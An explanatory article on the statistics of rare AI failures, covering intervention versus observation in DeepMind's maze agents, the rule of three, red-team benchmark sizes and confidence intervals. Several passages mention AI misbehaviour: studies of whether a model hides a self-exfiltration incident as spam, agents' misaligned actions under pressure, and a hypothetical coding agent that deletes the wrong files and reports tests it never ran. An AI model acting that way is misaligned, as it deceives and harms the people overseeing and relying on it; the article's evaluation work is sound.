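# Sampling error in causal claims about AI behaviour, and how it hides rare failures

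## What is a behavioural causal claim, and how do rollouts support it?

A behavioural causal claim is a claim that some feature of an AI system's situation makes a behaviour more likely, makes it less likely, or has no effect on it. For example, "This agent goes wherever the reward is" implies that moving the reward would move the agent. "This language model gets the answer wrong because of the variable names" is another such claim. Researchers often base these claims on experiments in which they change one feature of the situation, run the system many times and count what it does. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require understanding the neural network inside the system, so it works on any system that an experimenter can run repeatedly.

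Experimenters estimate the probabilities behind such a claim from a limited number of runs, so the estimates differ by chance from the true values. This difference, called sampling error, matters little when a behaviour occurs half the time, but it can change the conclusion when the behaviour is rare. A failure that happens once in ten thousand runs usually won't appear in a thousand, and an experimenter who counts zero failures may well report that there are none.

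A rollout is one complete run of an AI system in a test situation, from a starting state to an outcome that the experimenter scores. A failure mode is a distinct way the system behaves unacceptably. The failure probability is the chance that one rollout, drawn under stated conditions, ends in failure. The definition includes the conditions because a system may fail constantly in one kind of situation and never in another.

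### A maze with a misleading floor

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a 2021 DeepMind technical report, Déletang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on small simulated agents. They took six questions an analyst might ask about an agent, such as whether it relies on memory, and argued that answering them requires intervening as well as observing.

One of their cases is a T-shaped maze. An agent walks along a corridor and turns left or right at the junction, and a reward pill lies at one of the two ends. The floor is either grass or sand. In agent A's training mazes, one type of floor always went with a pill on the left and the other always went with a pill on the right. Call them the left floor and the right floor. Agent B trained on mazes in which floor and pill varied independently. The results for a pill on the left were these:

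| How often the agent goes left when... | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| the pill happens to lie on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| the experimenter puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |

The two agents look the same if we only observe them. When the experimenter places the pill and leaves the floor to chance, agent A goes left only slightly more than half the time, while agent B behaves as before. Agent A had learned to follow the floor, so it walks to the empty end when the floor and pill disagree. This failure can never appear in the mazes it normally meets, because the floor and pill always agree there.

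The top row of the table holds conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is how often an outcome occurs among rollouts in which a feature happened to take a given value. It is written P(T = left | R = left), where T is the end that the agent reaches and R is the location of the reward. The bottom row holds interventional probabilities. An interventional probability is how often the outcome occurs when the experimenter sets the feature to that value, and it is written P(T = left | do(R = left)). The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Researchers in other sciences need the same distinction, often when they can't run an experiment. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecological study, describes it as "observing" against "doing", and notes that predicting the result of doing requires either experimental evidence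 or a model of how the parts of the system influence each other.

More data does not turn one kind of probability into the other. The notebook in Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*, the code that accompanies the report, has another example, which is easy to check by hand. It simulates two agents, red and blue, who each move left or right. In every round, one of them is chosen at random to lead. The leader picks a direction at random and the follower copies it, except in a tenth of rounds, when the follower also picks at random. If red goes left and blue goes right, symmetry makes each equally likely to have led, and this remains true whether one watches ten thousand rounds, as many as the notebook simulates, or ten million.

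Now suppose the experimenter forces red to go right, and blue goes left. This happens half the time if blue is the leader, and in one round out of twenty if red is. The probability that blue led is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. To an onlooker, this disagreement looks the same as an unforced one, but the experimenter learns much about who led only when the move was forced.

### Two routes to an interventional probability

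The direct way to estimate an interventional probability is to intervene repeatedly and count the outcomes. DeepMind's notebook does this for the maze, starting from a saved state that contains both the agent and the maze. It gives each a new random seed, the number that fixes all later chance events, and moves the pill to the left end without changing the floor. The agent then acts for at most fifteen steps, and the program records which end it finishes at. The notebook repeats this for 100 seeds by default and divides the number of left turns by 100. Because the floor no longer indicates where the pill is, the result reveals whether the agent relies on the floor.

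The alternative is to calculate the interventional probability from rollouts in which nobody moved anything. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* presents this as a way around having to run a randomised experiment, which in medicine or economics may be impossible. The experimenter sorts the rollouts into cells. A cell is one combination of feature values for which the experimenter estimates a separate probability, for instance "pill on the left, right floor". The adjustment formula then averages the cell probabilities, weighting each by how common its background feature is. With F for the floor:

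P(T = left | do(R = left)) = P(T = left | R = left, F = left floor) × P(F = left floor) + P(T = left | R = left, F = right floor) × P(F = right floor)

The conditional probability averages the same two cells with different weights. It uses P(F = left floor | R = left), the share of left floors among mazes with a pill on the left, instead of P(F = left floor), the share among all mazes.

Numbers make the difference plainer. Déletang and colleagues do not print their cell values, so the ones here are invented to fit the published result. Suppose that with a pill on the left, agent A goes left in 0.996 of rollouts on the left floor and in 0.076 of rollouts on the right floor, and that each floor covers half of all mazes. The adjustment formula gives

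0.996 × 0.5 + 0.076 × 0.5 = 0.536.

The conditional probability uses weights of 1 and 0, because in the natural mazes a pill on the left always comes with the left floor. The result is 0.996 × 1 + 0.076 × 0 = 0.996. For agent B, both cells might be 0.996. The weights would then make no difference, which is what it means for the floor to be irrelevant to agent B.

The formula would also return 0.536 if agent A went left on the right floor in only 0.004 of rollouts and the left floor happened to make up 53.6 per cent of the sampled mazes. An error in either a cell or a weight can therefore make a computed interventional probability wrong.

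For the formula to work, the background feature must also meet two conditions given in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*. It must not be an effect of the feature under study, and it must block every path by which a common cause could link that feature to the outcome. Moving the pill in the maze does not change the floor, so the first condition holds. The second would fail if wall colour also varied with the pill and agent A paid attention to walls, because averaging over floors would then leave the influence of the walls mixed with that of the pill. An experimenter who moves the pill by hand and counts outcomes does not need to know about the walls, which is a strong reason to prefer direct counting wherever it is feasible.

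Agent A's case has a more basic obstacle. The natural mazes contain no left pill on a right floor, so no number of undisturbed rollouts can fill that cell. Déletang and colleagues had to force the system into the missing combinations to estimate what the agent does there. They calculated their published figures from a table that includes those cells, whereas the later notebook moves the pill and counts outcomes. For the same question, both procedures estimate the same number, but with different errors.

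### From counts to probabilities

Both routes start by counting the rollouts in which an event occurs. This technique, Monte Carlo estimation, approximates the probability of an event by how often it occurs in random trials. If it occurs in k of n rollouts, the estimate is k/n, which approaches the true probability as n grows. The notebook prints this fraction, so if 54 of 100 rollouts go left, it prints 0.54.

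For the report itself, Déletang and colleagues did something slightly different. They placed a flat prior on each probability table, which is the assumption that before any data every value of the probability is equally likely. For an event that either happens or does not, the data then reshape this flat curve by Bayes' rule. After k events in n rollouts, the plausibility of a value p is proportional to

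p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

and the average of p under that curve is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

It is as if the experimenter had started with two extra rollouts in hand, one with the event and one without. (With more than two possible outcomes the prior is a flat Dirichlet distribution, and each outcome gets one imaginary rollout of its own.)

The correction barely changes middling probabilities. For 54 events in 100 rollouts, it gives 55/102, or 0.539, instead of the plain fraction 0.540. It changes probabilities near 0 or 1 more. An agent that goes left in all 100 rollouts gets 101/102, or 0.990, and an entry such as 0.996 can likewise come from a cell with no misses. An empty cell has no plain fraction, because 0/0 is undefined, but the flat prior assigns it 1/2. That number contains no information about the agent, yet a reader who sees only the final probability cannot distinguish it from the 1/2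 of a cell in which hundreds of rollouts split evenly.

### The same design on language models

Déletang and colleagues proposed in their discussion that the method carries over to language models, and researchers now use it there routinely. The experimenter edits the prompt or the model's simulated environment, samples new outputs, called rollouts, and scores them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure for odd behaviours in ordinary user conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain code with a function for drawing random numbers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but its arithmetic did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. The model misstated the range of results in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b" and the rest of the function unchanged, it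 made the error in 1 of 30.

This is direct counting, since the experimenter wrote both versions of the prompt. It does not guarantee a clean comparison, because an edit to a text can easily change more than the feature of interest. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model as a judge to filter out experiments that altered several things at once. They treat the measured change in the rate as ground truth, but are more cautious about their pipeline's explanations of why it changed.

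When a model acts as an agent, the environment takes the place of the maze. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examines how a model's surroundings contribute to unsanctioned behaviour. In one test, the model works as an email spam filter, and the experimenters check whether it marks a self-exfiltration incident (an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control) as spam. In another, a user tells the model to send an email opposing a costly purchase of computer chips, and the experimenters measure how often it refuses. Scoring is less clear-cut in these tests than in a maze. For example, the experimenters acknowledge that people could disagree about whether a refusal is evidence of misalignment. Two laboratories could therefore run identical rollouts and report different failure probabilities.

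The background conditions can matter even more than they did for agent A. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports experiments that start from a fixed baseline scenario and change one factor at a time to measure the effect on an agent's rate of misbehaviour. In a preliminary version, where the environment gave strict feedback and immediately blocked misaligned actions, lowering the stakes of the scenario reduced misbehaviour by 11.3 percentage points. In the main experiment, which used the same model and scenarios but only medium feedback in the baseline, lowering the stakes increased misbehaviour. The claim that lower stakes make this agent behave better is therefore true under the strict feedback but false under the medium feedback. The adjustment formula would average the two effects according to how often each kind of feedback occurs in actual use, and researchers can seldom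 learn that from a test environment.

### What the maze study left out

The maze results for agent A and agent B differ so much that their precision hardly matters for this comparison. Sampling error does not explain a drop from 0.996 to 0.536 when the figures come from 1,000 rollouts. The same table would be much weaker evidence that agent B is safe, or of how often it fails.

Déletang and colleagues acknowledged in their closing discussion that they had not quantified the uncertainty of their estimates, and warned that the estimated probabilities of failure modes could be too low as a result. They gave only the number of samples as a guide to precision.

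## What does a sample without failures establish?

The probability 0.996 recurs in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, the DeepMind study of agents A and B. Agent B walks to the pill with probability 0.996 in every test of whether it does so. In a second maze, an agent with an internal memory reaches the correct end with probability 0.996 after the experimenter has pushed it to the opposite wall. In a third test, where agents prefer either red or green pills, an analyst who sees an agent take a red one concludes with probability 0.996 that it prefers red. It is unlikely that such different tasks would all go wrong four times in a thousand.

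The flat prior explains the number better. The first maze has two floors and two pill positions, so 1,000 rollouts put about 250 in each of the four cells. If agent B made no mistake in a cell of 250, the formula gives

(250 + 1) / (250 + 2) = 251/252 = 0.996.

The 0.004 shortfall from 1 would then come entirely from the one imaginary failure that the prior adds. In that case, nobody saw agent B go the wrong way, and 0.996 was the highest value the calculation could return.

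Déletang and colleagues print no counts for single cells, so this is an inference from the arithmetic, and other counts also fit. One failure in 500 rollouts gives 500/502, and three in 1,000 give 998/1,002, both of which round to 0.996. So does the value for a cell with no failures in anywhere from 221 to 283 rollouts. Still, other entries fit the same reading. An agent without memory, pushed to the opposite wall, recovers in one condition with probability 0.004, which matches 1/252, the value for no successes in 250. In a test with a key and a door, an agent that habitually fetches the key does so with probability 0.998 when the door is closed and 0.996 when it is open. The study doesn't give the number of rollouts for this test, but 1,000 rollouts split evenly between the two conditions would produce these figures if the agent never missed the key with the door closed (501/502) and missed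 it once with the door open (500/502). This 0.996 would then include a real failure, unlike the 0.996 from the maze.

Later calculations carry the imaginary failure along. In the pill-colour test, the agent faces two rooms, only one of which is open, and takes a red pill. Would it also have taken a red pill if the other room had been open? There are two ways for that to happen. It prefers red (0.996) and acts on the preference (0.996), or it prefers green (0.004) and takes red by mistake (0.004):

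0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992.

This is the published figure. To four decimal places, the study gives 0.9920, which matches cells of 247 clean rollouts, while cells of exactly 250 would give 0.9921. The apparent chance that the agent would have chosen differently has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, perhaps without any observed mistakes. Déletang and colleagues treat 0.992 as approximately 1, which is reasonable for studying what the agent prefers. But the figure can't show how often the agent errs, because in a clean cell the 0.4 per cent depends only on the number of rollouts.

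### The rule of three

A clean sample does limit how often the agent can fail, provided that the rollouts are independent and the scoring is right. With a failure probability of p, one rollout stays clean with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The exact 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has shrunk to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

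For 250 rollouts without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1.19 per cent. If the agent failed more often than that, more than 95 in 100 studies of this size would contain at least one failure. The bound is about three times the 0.4 per cent that a reader might infer from the table.

Logarithms give a version for mental arithmetic. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

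p ≈ 3/n.

For 250 rollouts, this rule of three gives 1.2 per cent. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of endoscopic operations. They recommended it for samples of more than 30. The rule errs on the cautious side. For 30 clean cases it gives 10 per cent, compared with an exact bound of 9.5 per cent, and for five it gives 60 per cent, compared with 45.

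The flat prior gives nearly the same limit. After n clean rollouts, the plausibility of each p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and 95 per cent of the total lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). For 250 rollouts, this limit is again 1.19 per cent. Half of the plausibility lies below 0.28 per cent, and the average is 0.40 per cent. A table that reports only the average therefore omits the long tail of higher failure rates.

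Other priors would give other numbers. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, compared the common priors meant to express ignorance and found that only the flat prior and one other agree with the rule. The Jeffreys prior, for example, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, puts the average at 0.2 per cent and the 95 per cent limit at about 0.8 per cent after 250 rollouts without a failure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such disagreements as a reason to stop trying to express ignorance and to build the prior from existing knowledge. That is good advice for a hospital with records of similar operations. It is harder to follow for a new AI system, particularly when the developer is also the tester, because a prior built on the developer's confidence would lower the estimated risk before the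 first rollout.

The same paper warns that cautious bounds can backfire when reused in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar point, that combining bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose an agent must find a file and then edit it, and each step has gone without failure in 250 tests. Adding the two 95 per cent bounds gives 2.4 per cent. Under the flat prior, though, the chance that the two failure probabilities add up to more than 2.4 per cent is less than 2 per cent, not 5, and the 95 per cent limit for their sum is about 1.9 per cent.

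If an agent fails twice in 250 rollouts under one prompt and never in 250 under another, an analyst who records 2/250 for the first and 3/250 for the second will rank the second prompt as worse, though it produced no failures. The first figure is an estimate of the failure rate, while the second is an upper bound on it. A causal claim about the two prompts should compare two estimates or two upper bounds.

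Any bound also applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand rollouts of agent A without a failure in its natural mazes would put its failure probability there below 0.3 per cent, but the agent would still usually walk to the empty end in mazes where the floor and the pill don't match.

The unit of counting also matters. A reader of the blog post *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* objected that 200 pages without a typo and 200 sentences without a typo both give a bound of 1.5 per cent, although the pages are obviously stronger evidence of good proofreading. The blogger replied that one figure bounds the chance of a typo per page and the other the chance per sentence. Similarly, a rollout may be fifteen steps in a maze or a whole day of programming, and the same number of clean rollouts would give the same bound per rollout.

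### How often a study misses a failure mode

Before starting, an experimenter can also use (1 − p)^n to calculate how likely a study of n rollouts is to miss a failure mode that has probability p.

| Rollouts, all clean | 95% upper bound | Chance of missing p = 1% | Chance of missing p = 0.1% | Chance of missing p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
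| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | under 0.1% | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |

A cell of 250 rollouts, like those in the maze study, would probably reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred rollouts, but it would miss one that happens once in a thousand 78 per cent of the time. Even if all 1,000 rollouts went into a single cell, the chance of missing it would still be 37 per cent. The bottom row has the same 37 per cent for a failure that happens once in ten thousand, because the chance of a miss depends on the expected number of failures, n times p, which is one in both cases.

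Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They studied how often a language model, given the start of a passage from its training data, continues it almost word for word. If a passage has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in each sample, they calculate that it takes 693 samples to have an even chance of seeing it at least once, 2,995 for a 95 per cent chance, and 5,296 for a 99.5 per cent chance.

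### Why most small studies report too little

The plain fraction k/n is an unbiased estimate. If many laboratories repeated the same study, the average of their fractions would equal the true failure probability. For rare failures, however, hardly any laboratory would report a figure near that average. Take an agent that fails in 0.05 per cent of rollouts, and let each laboratory run it 1,000 times:

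| Failures seen | Share of studies | Estimate k/n | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 0 | no failures at all |
| 1 | 30.3% | 0.1% | twice too high |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.2% | four times too high |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 0.3% or more | at least six times too high |

So 61 per cent of the laboratories report zero. The other 39 per cent all report at least double the true value, because the lowest rate a laboratory can report after seeing a failure is 1/1,000. Their average estimate is 0.127 per cent, about two and a half times the true value. Two laboratories could test the same agent, publish "no failures" and "one failure in 500", and appear to contradict each other although neither made a mistake.

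The chance of seeing no failure is close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. This chance exceeds one half when np is below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Below that point, most studies therefore see no failures and underestimate the failure rate. The minority that see a failure overestimate it, which makes the average across studies correct. Most studies can still underestimate the rate at higher values of np. With 1.2 expected failures, for example, 66 per cent of studies see none or one and so underestimate it. The imbalance fades only as the expected number grows.

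The flat prior replaces this error with a different one. In the example, its estimate after no failures is 1/1,002, which is the lowest it can give and still twice the true rate. For failures this rare, it overstates the risk in every study, by an amount that depends on how many rollouts the laboratory ran. It can still understate the risk of more common failures. After 250 rollouts without a failure, it gives 0.4 per cent, although 1 per cent is also compatible with the data. Déletang and colleagues' warning that failure probabilities might come out too low applies in that case, and also when a reader rounds a probability of 0.996 up to "always".

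How large is the error as a fraction of the thing being measured? The standard error of k/n, a measure of how far estimates typically scatter around the truth, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is approximately

1/√(np).

With 1,000 rollouts, the relative error is 3 per cent for a failure probability of one half but 141 per cent for a probability of 0.05 per cent, so in the second case the typical error is larger than the probability itself. Reducing the relative error to 10 per cent takes about a hundred failures, and therefore 100/p rollouts, where p is the failure probability. For a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, that is 100,000 rollouts, the figure that Cooper and colleagues give for their memorised passages. Reducing the relative error to 1 per cent would take ten million.

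Their worked example shows that even a less rare event takes many samples to estimate. The model Llama 2 7B reproduces a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in roughly one continuation out of a hundred. After 30 samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate ran from 0 to more than 10 per cent, and the estimate settled only after thousands of samples.

Detecting a failure mode therefore takes far fewer rollouts than measuring its rate. About 3/p rollouts are usually enough to see it once, while estimating p to within a tenth of its value takes about 100/p. The blog post *First time seeing a rare event* describes how the estimate jumps from 0 to 1/n at the first occurrence, which is an infinite relative increase. The estimate of 0 was already accurate in absolute terms, since the true value probably lay between 0 and 3/n. Whether absolute accuracy is enough depends on how often people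 will use the system.

### What a small failure probability means over many uses

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The agent that fails in 0.05 per cent of rollouts has a 39 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses, and a 99.3 per cent chance in 10,000. Yet most laboratories that tested it 1,000 times saw no failures. A failure with a probability of 0.01 per cent does not appear in 90 per cent of such tests, but has a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in the first 10,000 uses.

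By the same formula, if the true failure probability is exactly at the 95 per cent bound from n clean rollouts, the chance of N further uses without failure is 0.05^(N/n). After 250 clean rollouts, the probability of at least one failure would then be 70 per cent over 100 uses and 95 per cent over 250. This is the worst case that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level, not a forecast. A clean test therefore cannot rule out, at that level, a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in a deployment of the same size. A clean test of several thousand operations would be reassuring for a surgeon with a few hundred patients a year, but a language model that handles millions of conversations a day can pass a test of that size and still produce hundreds of failures daily.

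### A clean result as evidence between two failure rates

An upper bound limits how bad a system could be, but the decision is often between two specific hypotheses, such as whether a new training method halved the failure probability or left it unchanged. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over the other. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

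In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the ratio to red-team evaluations, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's laboratory, and so has a professional stake in how the industry judges such tests, but the argument rests on arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

One example uses AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model responds harmfully either to 0.1 per cent of such requests or to half as many, and it gets through all 520 without a failure. The probability of that is

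0.999^520 = 0.594 at the higher rate, and

0.9995^520 = 0.771 at the lower.

The likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771 = 0.77, as Kaur reports. Someone who began with even odds would lower their probability for the higher rate only slightly after seeing the benchmark result, from 50 to 44 per cent.

At ten times the rate, the same benchmark does much better. If the choice is between 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.073, and even odds fall to 7 per cent. Kaur's main point is that benchmarks are informative about common harms and nearly useless for rare ones, and that an evaluator can calculate where the change comes. To first order, shifting the odds by a factor of K takes

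n ≈ ln K / (p(1 − r))

clean trials, where p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate as a fraction of it. For r = 0.5, the exact requirements are these:

| What the clean result should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of missing the failure | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shifted tenfold towards the lower rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shifted a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

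The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. It should approve the model only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100, which requires the shift in the bottom row.

The ratio depends on the rival hypothesis. It is 0.77 when the alternative to a 0.1 per cent failure rate is half that rate. It would be 0.594 if the alternative were a model that never fails, because a clean run would then be certain under the alternative. Halving is hard to detect from a clean run because a model with either failure rate produces clean runs fairly often. Kaur chose it because, according to the paper, a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement claimed most often in safety reports.

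Even a sample with one failure can favour the lower of two possible failure rates. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, one failure in 520 trials has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate, which makes it somewhat stronger evidence than a clean run. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the same ratio is about 0.15, so one failure favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean run does. About five failures would be expected at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, so a single failure is less likely at the higher rate. For 520 trials, when the lower rate is half the higher, a clean run is the stronger evidence if the higher rate is above roughly 0.13 per cent.

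This holds only when the question is which of two rates is correct. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible failure practically settles it, but no number of clean runs does. Kaur separates these questions, and anyone making a safety argument should too, because a clean sample can support the claim that a failure is rarer than before but not the claim that the system cannot produce it.

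Kaur also considers clean results hopeless below a certain failure rate. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, no clean result will shift the odds even twofold for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. The ceiling of 100,000 is a fairly arbitrary assumption. A large laboratory can send a model a million short prompts, but 100,000 agent runs of several hours each would be out of reach for most. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so ten times as many would lower it to about 1.4 in a million. More expensive rollouts mean fewer trials, so this way of certifying a system stops working at a higher failure rate.

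Better tests can provide more evidence than larger ones. If a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model nine times out of ten and an acceptable one only once in ten, its failure to break a model shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to achieve the same shift at a rate of 0.1 per cent. A campaign that would break unsafe models 90 per cent of the time and acceptable ones 85 per cent of the time would shift the odds only by a factor of 1.5, though it would look equally powerful to someone who knew only the first percentage. Kaur invented these numbers as an illustration. Real evaluators would have to measure the success rate against unsafe models on a model known to be unsafe, and the rate against acceptable models is even harder to establish.

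The paper also compares eight existing test suites with these requirements. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight, so the suites differ only in size in this audit. The results describe how much a suite of a given size could show, not what any of them has found. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

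With those reservations, seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of missing a 1 per cent failure rate below 5 per cent. None is large enough to do the same for a 0.1 per cent rate. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 12 per cent for SafetyBench, the largest at 2,100 questions, 59 per cent for AdvBench, and 73 per cent for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish the upper bound instead of merely stating that they observed no harmful output. For AdvBench that would be 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. The bound is easy to calculate, and it lets readers judge whether a failure rate that high would be acceptable for the intended use.

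### Failure modes that nobody has seen

The rule of three limits a system's total failure probability, summed over all the ways it can fail. Suppose an agent has 100 separate failure modes, each with a probability of one in 100,000. Their total probability is 0.1 per cent, so 37 per cent of studies with 1,000 rollouts will contain no failures. If a failure does occur and the developers completely fix that failure mode, 99 per cent of the total failure probability remains.

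When a sample contains some failures, it also holds a clue to how much remains hidden. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next rollout will show a failure mode nobody has seen yet as

(number of failure modes seen exactly once) / n.

If a given rollout had come last, its failure mode would have been new only if no other rollout in the sample had shown it. The share of rollouts whose mode appears nowhere else in the sample therefore indicates how often a fresh rollout shows a new mode. Averaged over repeated studies, this share equals the probability of meeting a new mode after n − 1 rollouts, which for large n is almost the same as the probability after n.

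Suppose 1,000 rollouts of a programming agent contain twelve failures. In five the agent deletes the wrong file, in three it reports tests it never ran, and the other four are each of a different kind. The overall failure rate is 1.2 per cent, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next rollout fails in a new way is 4/1,000, or 0.4 per cent. Fixing the two repeated problems would remove two thirds of the observed failures but leave that estimate unchanged. If the twelve failures had instead been six wrong deletions and six false test reports, the estimate would be zero.

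The Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely the scorer sorts failures. If the scorer files all four odd cases under "miscellaneous", four modes seen once become one mode seen four times, and the estimate drops to zero even though the agent hasn't changed. The estimate also relies on a count of rare events, which could easily have been two or seven instead of four. A sample with no failures has no single cases to count, so the estimate is zero however many failure modes the system has, and the experimenter has to fall back on the bound of 3/n on their combined rate.

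## Which interval belongs with an estimated failure probability?

The 3/n bound applies only when no failures are observed. If one or five of 250 rollouts fail, the experimenter needs an interval with both a lower and an upper limit, and there are several methods for computing one. Each method is meant to produce intervals that contain the true failure probability 95 per cent of the time, but when failures are rare, some methods produce intervals that contain it much less often.

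Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which an interval rule captures the true value. It is a property of the rule, and nobody can check it from a single interval, which either contains the true failure probability or doesn't. To calculate coverage, one assumes a true failure probability, lists every count of failures that a study might produce, and adds up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the assumed value. The stated level, such as 95%, is the nominal coverage, and a rule undercovers when its actual coverage is lower.

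### Five rules

The normal approximation, or Wald interval, is the one in most textbooks. It takes the observed fraction p̂ = k/n and goes 1.96 standard errors to each side:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The rule computes the standard error from the estimate itself, so when p̂ is 0 the standard error is 0 too, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which values of p are compatible with the data. It keeps each p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, with the standard error computed from p instead of p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

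(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + 0.96).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. If a study observes k failures, the interval's upper end is the failure probability p at which 2.5 per cent of studies would have k or fewer failures, and its lower end is the p at which 2.5 per cent would have k or more.

The other two rules are Bayesian. A credible interval contains the true value with 95 per cent probability, given the prior and the data. With the flat prior, the posterior distribution of p after k failures in n rollouts is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the usual interval excludes 2.5 per cent of the probability at each end. The Jeffreys prior gives Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) instead. Statisticians usually set the lower end of the Jeffreys interval to 0 when there are no failures.

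For a cell of 250 rollouts, like those in the maze study, the rules give these intervals:

| Rule | 0 failures | 1 failure | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.38% to 1.18% | 0.26% to 3.74% |
| Wilson | 0 to 1.51% | 0.07% to 2.23% | 0.86% to 4.60% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 1.46% | 0.01% to 2.21% | 0.65% to 4.61% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 1.00% | 0.04% to 1.85% | 0.77% to 4.33% |
| Flat prior | 0.01% to 1.46% | 0.10% to 2.20% | 0.88% to 4.59% |

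When a sample contains no failures, the Wald interval runs from zero to zero, which would mean that the agent certainly never fails. With one to three failures, the interval includes negative probabilities.

The bootstrap is popular but does no better. It draws new samples of 250 from the observed rollouts, with replacement, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting estimates as the interval. If the original sample contains no failures, the new samples won't either, so the interval is again 0 to 0 however many are drawn. One failure in the original sample gives 0 to 1.2 per cent, and five give 0.4 to 4.0 per cent.

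### What the simulations tested

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of language models should stop using normal-approximation intervals on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent Wald interval contained it 92.5 per cent of the time, and both the Wald and bootstrap intervals did worse on smaller datasets. The Wilson and flat-prior intervals stayed close to their nominal level at every size.

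The flat prior was certain to do well, because Bayes' rule guarantees that 95 per cent credible intervals contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time, on average, when the true rates are drawn from the analyst's prior. In a stronger test, reported in an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the flat prior but simulated models that mostly do well or mostly do badly. The Bayesian intervals generally contained the true rate at least as often as those from the normal approximation, but the normal approximation has poor coverage when failures are rare.

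The simulation also provides little evidence about rare failures, because its rates were spread evenly and only about one in a hundred lay below 1 per cent. The Wald interval always misses the true rate when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, but such samples made up only about 2 per cent of the datasets of size 100.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes evalstats, a software package that picks a statistical method for the user. Arawjo simulated evaluations of 15 to 100 items, using both artificial distributions and subsets of real benchmark results, with 2,000 repetitions for intervals on a single average. For pass-or-fail data, the package defaults to the Wilson interval. Bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often in almost every setting, and Arawjo advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items.

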